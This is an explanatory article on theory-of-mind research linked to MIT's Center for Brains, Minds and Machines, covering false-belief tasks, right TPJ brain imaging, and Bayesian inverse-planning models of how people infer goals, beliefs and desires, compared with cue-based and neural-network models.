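# Theory of mind research at the MIT Center for Brains, Minds and Machines

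## The centre and the question it studied

The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) was a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studied how brains produce intelligence and how engineers might reproduce it in machines. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it from 2013 to August 2025. Part of its work concerned theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and goals to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. For example, someone who sees a neighbour pat her pockets, frown and turn back to her front door immediately concludes that she wants her keys and thinks they are inside, without seeing the keys or being told what she is thinking.

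The neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and their colleagues have tried to explain how people infer others' mental states from their movements. Their main proposal, inverse planning, is that an observer assumes other people act roughly rationally and reasons backwards from their actions to their goals and beliefs.

### The centre and its people

CBMM grew out of the MIT Intelligence Initiative, which Tenenbaum and the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio had proposed and MIT launched in 2011. The NSF announced the new centre in September 2013, with Poggio as its head and $25 million for the first five years. According to MIT News' *Artificial-intelligence research revives its old ambitions*, the centre began with 20 affiliated faculty members, ten from MIT, five from Harvard and the rest from five other institutions. Social intelligence was one of four research themes.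 The others were neural circuits, the development of intelligence in children, and the integration of vision, language and motor skills.

It is hard to say how large a part theory of mind played in the centre's work. MIT Better World's *The Matter of Minds* (2016) described it as the subject of much of that work. That description fits the later years less well. The ten most recent CBMM memos listed by the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence, dated from December 2023 to July 2025, are about the theory of learning and neural networks, not theory of mind.

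The Quest is a larger MIT initiative that launched in 2018 and was renamed in 2025 after a gift. Many CBMM researchers also work there. CBMM's funding ended on 31 August 2025. Tenenbaum is the Quest's director of science. The MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President* (2025) lists Saxe as a collaborator on the Quest's project about how infants and children learn. In January 2026, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported that the Quest planned to start a separate Social Intelligence Mission.

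Inverse planning is older than CBMM. Chris Baker, then a graduate student at MIT, published a first version with Tenenbaum and Saxe in 2005, and their main experiments on goals followed in 2009. Also in 2009, Tomer Ullman, another of Tenenbaum's students and later a professor at Harvard, extended the approach to agents that help or hinder each other. Less than a year after the centre opened, Saxe told Humphries (2014), in *What Am I Thinking About You?*, that she and Tenenbaum had been working "for years" on a mathematical account of what it means to see someone as having a goal. The 2017 model that infers beliefs and desires together, however, dates from the centre's lifetime. Work after August 2025 is by the same people but is not CBMM work.

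The centre's social intelligence programme studied a narrower question than theory of mind as a whole. It asked what a viewer can tell about people from a few seconds of silent video, which CBMM called nonverbal social perception. The researchers planned to show participants short clips of real people and ask them to judge what a person intends, whether two people are interacting, what their relationship is, or who belongs to which group. They would then remove some of the visual information from the clips to see which cues each judgement depends on. They also planned to scan the brains of adults, children and six-month-old infants watching social scenes. They proposed to model viewers as making probabilistic inferences about "boundedly rational planners", agents who plan sensibly but imperfectly.

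Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist who maps specialised regions of the human brain, worked on this programme and described it in a 2015 lecture. One project in the lecture, by Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam and Ken Nakayama at Harvard, had two people face each other through a sheet of glass with two paper targets on it. One person reached for a target, and the other, the "goalie", tried to touch the same one as soon as possible. Goalies moved their hand towards the correct target within about 150 milliseconds, too fast to be responding to the other person's moving finger. They were picking up small shifts of posture that came before the reach, and did so from the first few trials, with no time to learn the cues.

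Such a result fits the rival, cue-based account, in which people read mental states directly from features of movement, without a model of the agent's mind. The goalie needs to know which way the hand will go, and posture is enough for that. It is less obvious that posture, or any other visible cue, could be enough when the person being watched has a false belief.

### The false-belief task

Psychologists test that case with the false-belief task, which measures whether someone can predict what a person with a false belief will do. Saxe's chapter *The right temporo-parietal junction*, from around 2010, describes a standard version. A child watches a puppet put an object in location A. The puppet leaves, and someone moves the object to location B. When the puppet returns, the experimenter asks the child where the puppet will look for the object.

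Five-year-olds answer A, where the puppet last saw the object, while three-year-olds answer B, where the object is now. The younger children choose B confidently and far more often than they would by guessing. Researchers have found the same change between the ages of three and five in hundreds of studies and in many cultures.

The belief has to be false for the test to work. If the object had stayed at A, a child who knew nothing about minds could pass by reporting where the object was. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, trace this reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and add that in everyday life people mostly attribute true beliefs to each other. The task is therefore a diagnostic tool rather than a typical example of everyday social reasoning.

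The false-belief task also measures more than one ability. The child has to keep two versions of the world in mind and hold back the answer that is really true. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task about a misleading sign, which doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, so some of their difficulty must come from having to hold back the true answer. But that can't explain all of it. Saxe cites a comparison in which Chinese preschoolers beat American ones on every test of self-control and did no better on theory of mind. Autistic children who fail the false-belief task often do well on the version with signs or maps.

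That last pattern led researchers to suspect that theory of mind has its own mechanisms in the brain, which autism might affect selectively. They could not test the idea in healthy people until brain imaging became widely available.

### What brain imaging found

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls some seconds after the activity of nearby neurons. Around 2000, several laboratories used fMRI or an older method to scan people as they read stories about false beliefs, and repeatedly found activity in the same group of regions. One was the right temporo-parietal junction (right TPJ), a patch of cortex above and behind the right ear. However, a story about a false belief differs from an ordinary control text in many ways, such as including a person and describing a representation that does not match reality.

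Saxe and Kanwisher tried to separate these. In their first experiment, 25 adults read stories about a character's false belief and stories about a hidden physical process, such as a pot of water boiling dry overnight. In 22 of the 25, some part of the TPJ on one or both sides responded more to the belief stories. The second experiment used the false photograph, a control that developmental psychologists had invented for children. In one belief story, Emily believes John's claim that he owns a Porsche, but his car is a Ford. In the matching photograph story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film is developing. Both stories involve a representation that does not match the present world, but only in the belief story is that representation in someone's mind.

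Seven people took part in both experiments. In the region that the first experiment identified in each of them, the signal rose by an average of 1.6 per cent above rest for false beliefs and 0.7 per cent for false photographs. Participants took slightly longer over the photograph questions, so difficulty does not explain the gap. Stories about what a character wanted also produced a stronger response than descriptions of someone's height or clothes, and those physical descriptions produced no stronger a response than descriptions of objects, so the presence of a person does not explain the gap either.

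The finding has held up well. Dufour, Redcay and colleagues (2013), in *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample*, pooled eight years of scans comparing belief stories with photograph stories, and found the right TPJ region in 464 of 493 people (94 per cent). A competing explanation was that the region handles shifts of attention to unexpected events, because damage nearby impairs those shifts. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, scanned the same people at high resolution during both kinds of task. The two responses were adjacent, with the attention response about 10 millimetres higher, but averaging over many differently shaped brains had blurred them together.

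So there is good evidence that a particular piece of cortex is especially active when people think about thoughts. But this evidence does little to explain how that region, or the brain as a whole, works out what someone thinks, as Saxe acknowledges in her chapter. Her group compared true beliefs with false ones, reasonable with unreasonable ones, and common-sense beliefs with absurd ones (for instance, that swimming is a good way to grow fins). The average response of the right TPJ was equally high for all of them, so it can't be used to explain how an observer concludes that someone holds one belief rather than another.

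The autism results are a second reason for caution. The sample of Dufour and colleagues included 31 autistic adults, some of whom had shown difficulties with theory of mind in an earlier test of moral judgement. Their brain responses to the stories were indistinguishable from those of the other participants in size, place and strength. Evidently, people can reason about minds differently without differing on this measure.

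Researchers have since compared brain activity with specific models of the computation. In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) scanned 25 people watching ten-second animations of shapes that behaved as friends, rivals or neither. They used two models. The first, SIMPLE, works by inverse planning. It proposes goals and relationships for the shapes, simulates the paths that would follow, and compares these with the real paths. The second, SocialGNN, is a neural network that classifies the scene from visible features such as position, speed and contact, without representing goals. The team checked whether videos that a model treated as similar also produced similar patterns of brain activity.

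The researchers had expected inverse planning to explain activity in the right TPJ, and the feature-based model to explain activity in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a nearby region that responds to seen interactions. Instead, each model explained part of the activity in both regions that the other model did not. Perhaps both regions carry out both computations, or perhaps each specialises in one and they exchange results faster than fMRI can detect. Either way, activity in the right TPJ does not show whether inverse planning is going on. Behavioural experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can write down a model, derive its predictions, and compare them with what people say about the same scene.

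### The ideas behind the models

A model of this kind needs some assumption that connects minds to actions, or the actions would carry no information about the mind. Dennett supplied a general one, which he called the intentional stance. Taking this stance towards something means treating it as an agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. A person who knows nothing about a chess program's code can predict its next move this way, by asking what a player who wanted to win would do.

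György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues found signs of a simpler form of this expectation in one-year-olds. In their 1995 experiment, infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the small circle sometimes made the same jump and sometimes went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it and the direct path was new. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way showed no such difference. The natural reading is that the first group expected the circle to take the shortest available route to its goal and found the needless jump odd. But this is an inference from looking time, which is an indirect measure.

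Gergely and Csibra called this the teleological stance. It relates an action to a goal and the physical obstacles in the way, without considering the agent's beliefs, because the infant can assume the agent is responding to the world as it is. Adults also need to take beliefs into account. In the inverse planning models, the principle of rational action is the expectation that agents pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe. Considering the agent's belief makes no difference when it is true, but the correct answer in the false-belief task depends on it.

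The principle runs from mind to action, and the observer has to go the other way. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, allows the reversal:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal after seeing an action (the posterior) is proportional to the product of two things: the probability of the goal beforehand (the prior) and the probability that an agent with that goal would take the action. Suppose a woman leaving her office is equally likely to be heading for a café or for the station. She turns left, which she would do nine times in ten on the way to the café and three times in ten on the way to the station. The café is now three times as likely as the station, so its probability has risen from 50 to 75 per cent.

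Those figures of nine and three in ten come from a model of planning. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical description of an agent choosing actions in a world it sees completely. It lists the situations the agent can be in, the actions open to it, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and what the agent gains or loses along the way. From these a computer can work out which actions serve a given goal best. With a small penalty for every step, the circle's jump is a good plan when the barrier is there and a wasteful one when it isn't. An MDP is enough for the teleological stance, since nothing is hidden from the agent.

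A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that sees only part of the world and must act on its beliefs about the rest. The agent's belief is a set of probabilities over the possible states of the world, and the agent revises it, again by Bayes' rule, whenever it observes something new. The puppet in the false-belief task is such an agent. It saw the object go into location A but was absent when the object was moved, so it still assigns nearly all of the probability to A, and its best plan for getting the object is to walk there. An observer can run the same model in reverse to infer the puppet's belief from its actions. If the puppet wants the object and walks to the empty location, it most likely thinks the object is still there.

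## How goals are inferred from actions

An agent that sees everything around it has no false beliefs, so an observer who knows this has to work out only what the agent wants. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) built the models in *Action understanding as inverse planning* for this simpler case. They compared the models' predictions with the judgements of people who watched a dot move through a maze.

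### The maze model

The maze is a grid of 17 by 9 squares with a wall across part of it. The letters A, B and C mark three possible goals. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless the wall is in the way.

Baker and colleagues model the agent's planning as a Markov decision process (MDP) in which every move succeeds. A step up, down or sideways carries a penalty of 1, and a diagonal step carries a penalty of √2 (about 1.41) because it covers more ground. Staying still also carries a penalty of 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. The penalties stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the shortest path is the best plan.

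For any given goal, a computer can work out the cost of getting there from every square. It can then give each possible step a value, Q, which is minus the expected cost of the whole remaining journey if the agent takes that step first. A perfectly rational agent would always take the step with the highest Q. Real agents are less reliable, so the models use the softmax rule, under which the agent takes better actions more often but not always:

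P(action | position, goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × Q)

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent takes the better action. When β is 0 the agent moves at random, and as β rises it keeps more and more closely to the shortest path. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive steps gives the probability that an agent with a particular goal would take the whole path. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the goal:

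P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In an invented example, an agent goes around a wall instead of through a gap in it. If its goal is A, going around takes 10 units of effort and going through the gap takes 10.5. If its goal is B, going around takes 12 and going through the gap takes 10. For simplicity, the route is a single softmax choice rather than a series of steps.

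With β = 2, an agent that wants A takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.731. An agent that wants B takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, seeing the detour raises the probability that the agent wants A to 0.731/(0.731 + 0.018), or about 0.98. With β = 0.5, the two detour probabilities are about 0.56 and 0.27, and the probability of A rises only to 0.68. The detour is weaker evidence here because this agent often takes poor routes whatever its goal.

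The people in the experiments reasoned in a similar way. When the wall was solid and the agent went around it, they thought A and B were about equally likely, since the agent had to go that way to reach either. When the wall had a gap, they rated B much lower after the same movement, because the agent could have gone through the gap and didn't.

### What counts as a goal

The equation needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and there is more than one sensible way to draw up the list. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. Each of the three models they built explains her behaviour differently.

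In the fixed-goal model (M1), an agent has one destination and keeps it, so the only explanation for the woman's turn is erratic behaviour, which means a low β. The changing-goal model (M2) adds a probability, γ, that the agent switches goals after any step, so the woman may have changed her mind. The subgoal model (M3) adds a probability, κ, that the agent means to pass through some other place first, so she may have turned after stopping to post a letter.

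They also tested a heuristic (H), a simple version of the cue-based account. It uses only the agent's last move, picking the goal that this move brought the agent closer to. H is the changing-goal model with γ set to its maximum, so earlier moves carry no information about the current goal.

### The three experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations, each showing what the researchers described as an intelligent alien moving towards a goal. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each of three possible goals was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw 95 longer paths, each with an earlier point marked, and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal up to four times from different starting points. After each path, they rated whether the alien would take a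 direct or an indirect route from a new starting point.

The table shows the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The researchers used cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest, so a model doesn't score higher just because it has more adjustable parameters.

| Model | Present goal (experiment 1) | Earlier goal (experiment 2) | Future path (experiment 3) |
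|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly in the second experiment because they assume a single final goal for the whole path. Their predictions were the same at every point along it, whereas people's answers changed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task itself may have encouraged people to think of goals as changing.

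The third experiment reversed the order. A long enough list of subgoals can explain any path, so an observer needs a reason not to invent them. Under Bayes' rule, each particular subgoal starts with a low prior probability, so an observer should infer one only if it explains the path much better than a simple goal does. As this predicts, people expected another detour when the alien had gone far out of its way, and more so when it had passed through the same spot from several starting points. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model interpreted each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes, but at no particular place.

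Subgoals may also explain why infants who had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way were not surprised by another needless jump. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe simulated both groups of infants in an earlier version of the work, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. When the circle had jumped over a barrier, the model gave a high probability to a straight path once the barrier was gone. When the circle had jumped for no visible reason, the model inferred a subgoal of passing through a point in the air, which made another needless jump about as likely as a straight path.

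### Problems with the comparison

The heuristic did almost as well as the changing-goal model in the first experiment, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.97. All four models gave similar answers for most of the animations, because an agent heading straight for something is also moving towards it. High correlations were easy to get on this task. In an earlier analysis of it, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) tested 24 combinations of β and γ, including some in which the agent picked a new goal at random after every step, and the correlation never fell below 0.91.

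The better evidence comes from a small set of animations in which the agent's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but its whole path fitted one better. When the agent had gone around the wall despite the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic predicted about equal ratings. If the agent then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, but the fixed-goal model still predicted a higher rating for A. Only the changing-goal model matched both judgements well. These animations account for all of the heuristic's large errors, so people seem to use more of the path than the last move. The maze was designed to produce such cases, so it is unclear how often this matters elsewhere.

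A different model fits people's ratings best in the third experiment, which is also awkward. If researchers can choose a new kind of goal for each task, inverse planning becomes hard to refute. Baker and colleagues suggest that the participants were themselves working out which kind of goal the aliens had. To support this, they calculated how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using people's ratings. The changing-goal model explained the movements best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model did in the third, so the best model in each experiment was the same as when they used the ratings. This makes the choice of model less arbitrary, but the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results and did not test it on new data.

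The modellers also supplied much of the information needed to infer the goals. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent agent, and in the first two experiments they labelled its possible goals. They gave the models the cost of every step and the rule that moves always succeed, neither of which they had told the participants. People plausibly assume something similar, but Baker and colleagues say that future research should test this. Someone watching a stranger in a busy street has to think of the possible goals first, which may be harder than choosing among them.

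The ratings also do not show how people arrive at them. Observers might have a theory of how rational agents behave, or they might put themselves in the agent's place and use their own planning abilities. The same equation would fit either process. Baker and colleagues hoped to distinguish the two by testing whether the way people plan in a situation predicts how they interpret an agent in that situation.

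### Effort and reward

The maze models cannot represent how much an agent wants its goal. People often judge this from the agent's effort. Suppose a woman walks past a bowl of apples and climbs a ladder to pick a pear. She probably likes pears much more than apples, since the difference has to be worth the climb. If she takes an apple, an observer learns less, because she might still prefer pears but not enough to climb the ladder.

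In 2016, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and Tenenbaum proposed the naive utility calculus, a theory that people expect others to choose the action with the highest utility, meaning its reward minus its cost. An observer who can see the costs can therefore infer the rewards. This is still inverse planning, but with two unknowns, reward and cost, instead of one. Someone who doesn't climb a ladder to fetch a pear may dislike pears or may find ladders difficult, and the observer needs to see more choices to tell which.

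There is evidence that infants understand that actions have costs. The earlier jumping experiments left this open, since infants might only expect agents to go straight when nothing blocks them. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) therefore used a test in which both paths were curved. Twenty infants watched a ball with a face jump over tall barriers, always just high enough to clear them. Then a very low barrier appeared, and the ball made either a low jump or one of the high jumps they had already seen. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.4 seconds.

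In another experiment, the barriers at first stood beyond the goal, so the ball's high jumps were all unnecessary. Infants still expected a low jump when a low barrier later blocked the ball's way, so they can't have been assuming that it would keep moving as before. However, the reward was the same however the ball jumped, so these experiments don't show that infants weigh effort against reward. Liu and Spelke cite other work for the claim that children do this by age five.

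### Helping and hindering

Some goals depend on what another agent wants. Helping someone can mean pushing them, clearing their path or getting out of their way, and these movements have little in common visually. In 2009 Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, proposed that what they share is a relation between two agents' rewards:

helper's reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − cost of the helper's own action

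An agent with a positive ρ gains when the other does well, so it helps, while an agent with a negative ρ gains when the other does badly, so it hinders. The size of ρ sets how much effort the agent will put into helping or hindering. To plan, the helper needs a model of what the other agent is likely to do. The observer has to infer both agents' goals together from their movements alone.

Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults a maze containing a flower, a tree and two agents. The small agent wanted to reach either the flower or the tree, and its moves failed about 40 per cent of the time. The large agent wanted either to reach one of these objects or to help or hinder the small agent. It could push the small agent and, in half of the 24 scenarios, a boulder. Participants saw each scenario cut off at three points and then in full, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip, they chose a goal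 for each agent.

The study compared inverse planning with a cue-based model that used ten visible features, such as the distance between the agents and whether it was shrinking. The researchers fitted the cue-based model directly to the participants' answers. Across all the large agent's goals, inverse planning correlated with people's judgements at 0.83 and the cue-based model at 0.77. The cue-based model was slightly better at identifying when the large agent wanted the flower or the tree, but poor at distinguishing helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.73 for inverse planning. It also transferred badly, with a correlation of only 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one.

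This is stronger evidence for inverse planning than the small overall differences in the maze experiments, because the cue-based model was trained on people's answers and still failed on the judgements that most depend on understanding goals. However, the researchers also chose ranges for several of the inverse planning model's parameters that fitted the data well.

The model's inferences sometimes differed from participants' judgments. In one scenario, the small agent is already close to the flower when the large one comes up behind, pushes it one step nearer and goes off to the tree. Participants took the push as clear evidence of helping. Under the model it was not, because the small agent would probably have reached the flower anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. The model also implies that nobody helps with a hopeless task, but people often do. Human observers seem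 to consider the attempt to help as well as its effect.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

Ullman and colleagues took their examples partly from a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill while a second character helped it and a third hindered it. The infants preferred the helper, which many researchers took as a sign that infants already understand helping.

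Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, so laboratories ran a standard version of the experiment under ManyBabies, a framework for joint infant studies. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports tests of 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. The analysis included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of these, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, about what one would expect if they were choosing at random.

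The hill experiment is therefore poor evidence that infants evaluate others by their goals. Infants may still recognise helping without preferring helpers. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports four experiments in which infants and toddlers valued helpers when they had to infer what the other agent wanted. The preference may appear only in some scenes. Any claim that this kind of reasoning is present from the first year depends on how the infant findings are resolved, but the adult results of Ullman and colleagues do not.

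### A model without planning

The ten features in the cue-based model of 2009 were crude, and a better visual model might not have failed in the same way. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* (Malik and Isik, 2023) introduced such a model, SocialGNN, which Malik and colleagues later compared with brain scans. Leyla Isik knew the other side of the argument well from her time at MIT, where she did her doctorate with Poggio and worked with Kanwisher. Kanwisher introduced her when she returned to give a talk, *The neural computations underlying real-world social interaction perception*.

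SocialGNN turns each frame of an animation into a graph. Every agent and object is a node labeled with its position, speed, angle and size, and a link joins any two that are touching. The network processes the links, combines the result with its memory of earlier frames, and at the end classifies the relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Malik and Isik trained it on ratings from 308 people and compared it with the inverse planning model SIMPLE.

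On new animations of a familiar kind, SocialGNN predicted people's ratings more accurately than SIMPLE did, and its predictions matched people's ratings almost as closely as those ratings matched each other. A similar network without the graph did worse, even when the researchers gave it the same information about which things were touching. On 100 animations with new layouts and goals, SIMPLE was more accurate, but it needed thousands of times as much computing power.

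Training explains some of this, because SocialGNN learned from human ratings and SIMPLE did not. People's ratings differed systematically from the goals that had produced the animations. Of 296 animations in which the agents' relationship was meant to be neutral, people saw 200 as friendly or adversarial. A network trained on these ratings can learn this tendency, while a model designed to recover the true goals will tend to miss it. SIMPLE also doesn't rely purely on inverse planning, because it uses a trained visual model to shortlist explanations before it simulates any of them.

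SocialGNN clearly weakens the argument that only a model of goals can tell friends from rivals, but it does not show that people do without such a model. When Malik and Isik compared the detailed pattern of ratings across animations, each model explained something that the other did not. SocialGNN's separate contribution was much larger on the familiar kind of animation (0.43 against 0.14), while the two contributions were almost equal on the new kind (0.34 and 0.33). Malik and Isik concluded that people probably combine both methods.

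Tianmin Shu and Tenenbaum, who helped develop SIMPLE, later worked with Malik and Isik to compare the two models. They presented the comparison at a vision science conference as *Investigating the neural computations underlying visual social inference* (Malik, Shu and colleagues, 2024). The later brain-imaging study, by Malik, Shu and others but not Tenenbaum, suggests how the two methods might fit together. The researchers divided each animation into five parts and found that SocialGNN's match with brain activity rose early and then fell, while SIMPLE's grew steadily towards the end. Viewers may start with a quick visual impression and work out the goals as they see more. The analysis was exploratory, though, and the timing difference was statistically clear in the posterior superior temporal sulcus but not in the right TPJ.

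## How beliefs and desires are inferred together

The maze models of 2009 cannot represent a false belief, because the agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) always plans from the real state of the world. If a man goes to an empty cupboard for biscuits, the only explanations available in an MDP model are that he wanted something else or was behaving erratically. Most observers would say he thought there were biscuits in the cupboard.

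*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presented Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), a model that can reach this conclusion. BToM infers an agent's beliefs, desires and percepts (what the agent sees) together from the agent's movements. The paper's main example comes from an earlier version of the work, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011).

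### The food trucks

A hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

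People who watched an animation of this judged that the student liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least. They also judged that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. So they inferred both a desire for a truck that never appears in the scene and a false belief about where it was.

The student passed the Korean truck, so he must have hoped for something better. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so that wasn't what he was hoping for. That leaves the Mexican truck, and he would hardly have made the walk unless he thought there was a fair chance of finding it.

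The more he wants Mexican food, the less likely he has to think the Mexican truck is to be there for looking to make sense. In an invented example, a Korean lunch is worth 50 to him, a Mexican lunch is worth 90, and each step subtracts 1. The Korean truck is 5 steps from his office. He can see the far spot after walking another 7 steps, and reaching it takes 3 more. Going straight to the Korean truck is worth 50 − 5 = 45. Looking first is worth 90 − 15 = 75 if the Mexican truck is there, and 50 − 19 = 31 if he has to go back. Looking is therefore better if he thinks the chance that the Mexican truck is there is above 32 per cent. If a Mexican lunch were worth only 70, the chance would have to be above 58 per cent.

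The same walk could therefore come from a strong desire and a tentative belief, or from a weaker desire and a confident belief. An observer can't infer the desire without considering the belief, or vice versa.

### The model, factor by factor

BToM describes the student with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), so he can act on a false belief. For a single action, Bayes' rule gives:

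P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

It is easiest to read the right-hand side in the order in which things happen to the student.

P(percepts | situation) is the probability that he sees certain things from where he is. The model computes the area he can see in every direction, with buildings blocking the view. From the office door, he can see the Korean truck but not the far spot.

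P(new belief | percepts, old belief) describes how what he sees changes his beliefs. Suppose he starts out 60 per cent confident that the Mexican truck is in the far spot, with 20 per cent each for the Lebanese truck and for nothing. He learns nothing about the far spot by walking past the Korean truck, so these figures stay the same. When he comes around the building and sees the Lebanese truck, its probability rises to nearly 100 per cent.

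P(action | new belief, desires) represents planning. Each truck has a reward, each step has a small penalty, and the student weighs the two using what he currently believes. As in the maze models, the softmax rule allows for some poor choices.

The last factor is the prior, which gives about equal probability to a wide range of initial beliefs and desires before the student moves. The model then calculates how probable his path would be under each combination and gives more weight to the combinations that make the path probable. It keeps his desires fixed throughout the episode but allows his beliefs to change at every step.

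In the model, the student looks behind the building because looking is part of the best plan for getting lunch. The model does not include finding something out as a separate goal. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people do separate the two goals and might say the student's immediate goal was to see which truck was there.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of students walking to food trucks. The display shaded the areas each student could not see. The researchers varied the buildings, the starting point, the path and whether there was a truck in the far spot. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot before he set off.

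The second experiment tested whether people can learn about the world from someone's behaviour. 176 people recruited online saw an agent's path among three places where food carts could stand, but not the carts themselves. They knew that the agent liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They then rated how likely each of the six possible cart arrangements was.

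In one case, the agent looks at the north spot, goes to the west spot, and returns north to eat without checking the east. He must have found the Afghan cart closed in the west, or he would have stayed there. The north cart must be Burmese, because if it were Colombian he would have gone on to look for the Burmese cart in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and BToM's inference matched theirs.

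The researchers compared BToM with three alternatives. In one, the agent's beliefs are always true, and in another, walking takes no effort. The third, a movement heuristic, predicts ratings from how far the agent moved towards each place. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings in new scenes.

| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
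|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True beliefs only | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No action costs | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Unsurprisingly, a model that doesn't allow for false beliefs can't predict judgements about beliefs, but it also predicts judgements about desires less well. If the model assumes the student knew that the Mexican truck was absent, his detour is no evidence of whether he likes Mexican food. Similarly, if a model doesn't assume that he prefers shorter walks, his detour is no evidence that he expected to find anything.

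BToM also reproduced some finer patterns in people's judgments. When the student found the far spot empty and came back, neither people's judgments nor the model's inferences settled whether he had hoped for the Lebanese truck or the Mexican one.

### How far the results go

The movement heuristic predicted people's belief ratings as well as BToM. This weakens the claim that inferring beliefs requires a model of the agent's mind, at least in scenes this simple. In BToM's favour, the heuristic was the worst of the four models on desires, and the researchers had to fit it separately to each kind of judgement. It used 10 adjustable weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, where it still did much worse than BToM.

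The correlation of 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because it reflects differences between only seven types of scene, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and returns". People's desire ratings hardly varied within each type, and BToM did not predict the small differences there. For beliefs, it did predict some of the variation between scenes of the same type.

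Baker and colleagues also left out five of their 78 scenes and report on the other 73. In these five, the student took the longer way around a building when the shorter way would have been better whatever he wanted or believed. BToM cannot sensibly explain such a path, and in the 2011 analysis these scenes produced most of the model's largest errors. The published accuracy therefore applies to agents who behave fairly sensibly, though people also readily form opinions about agents who don't.

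The 2011 paper appears to describe the same experiment, but it left out the scenes that stopped partway, because many participants had found them confusing. Leaving them out made little difference to the correlations, which were 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs.

A more general objection is that nobody could do these calculations in their head. Finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, meaning the computation can grow beyond any practical limit as the problem gets larger. An observer using BToM has to solve many such problems, one for each combination of beliefs and desires. The researchers used approximate methods even for their small campus.

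Baker and colleagues reply that BToM describes what people compute, not how they compute it, a distinction they take from the vision scientist David Marr. People might, for example, start with no view about the student's beliefs, work out his desires from the whole path, and then use those desires to infer what he believed at the start. This would be far easier than considering every combination of beliefs and desires at once.

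The reply is reasonable, but as in the maze experiments, other processes could produce the same ratings, including a fast visual one trained on many examples. The researchers suggest that a neural network might do part of the inference in this way, and they leave developing and testing step-by-step accounts to future research.

### Emotions and punishment

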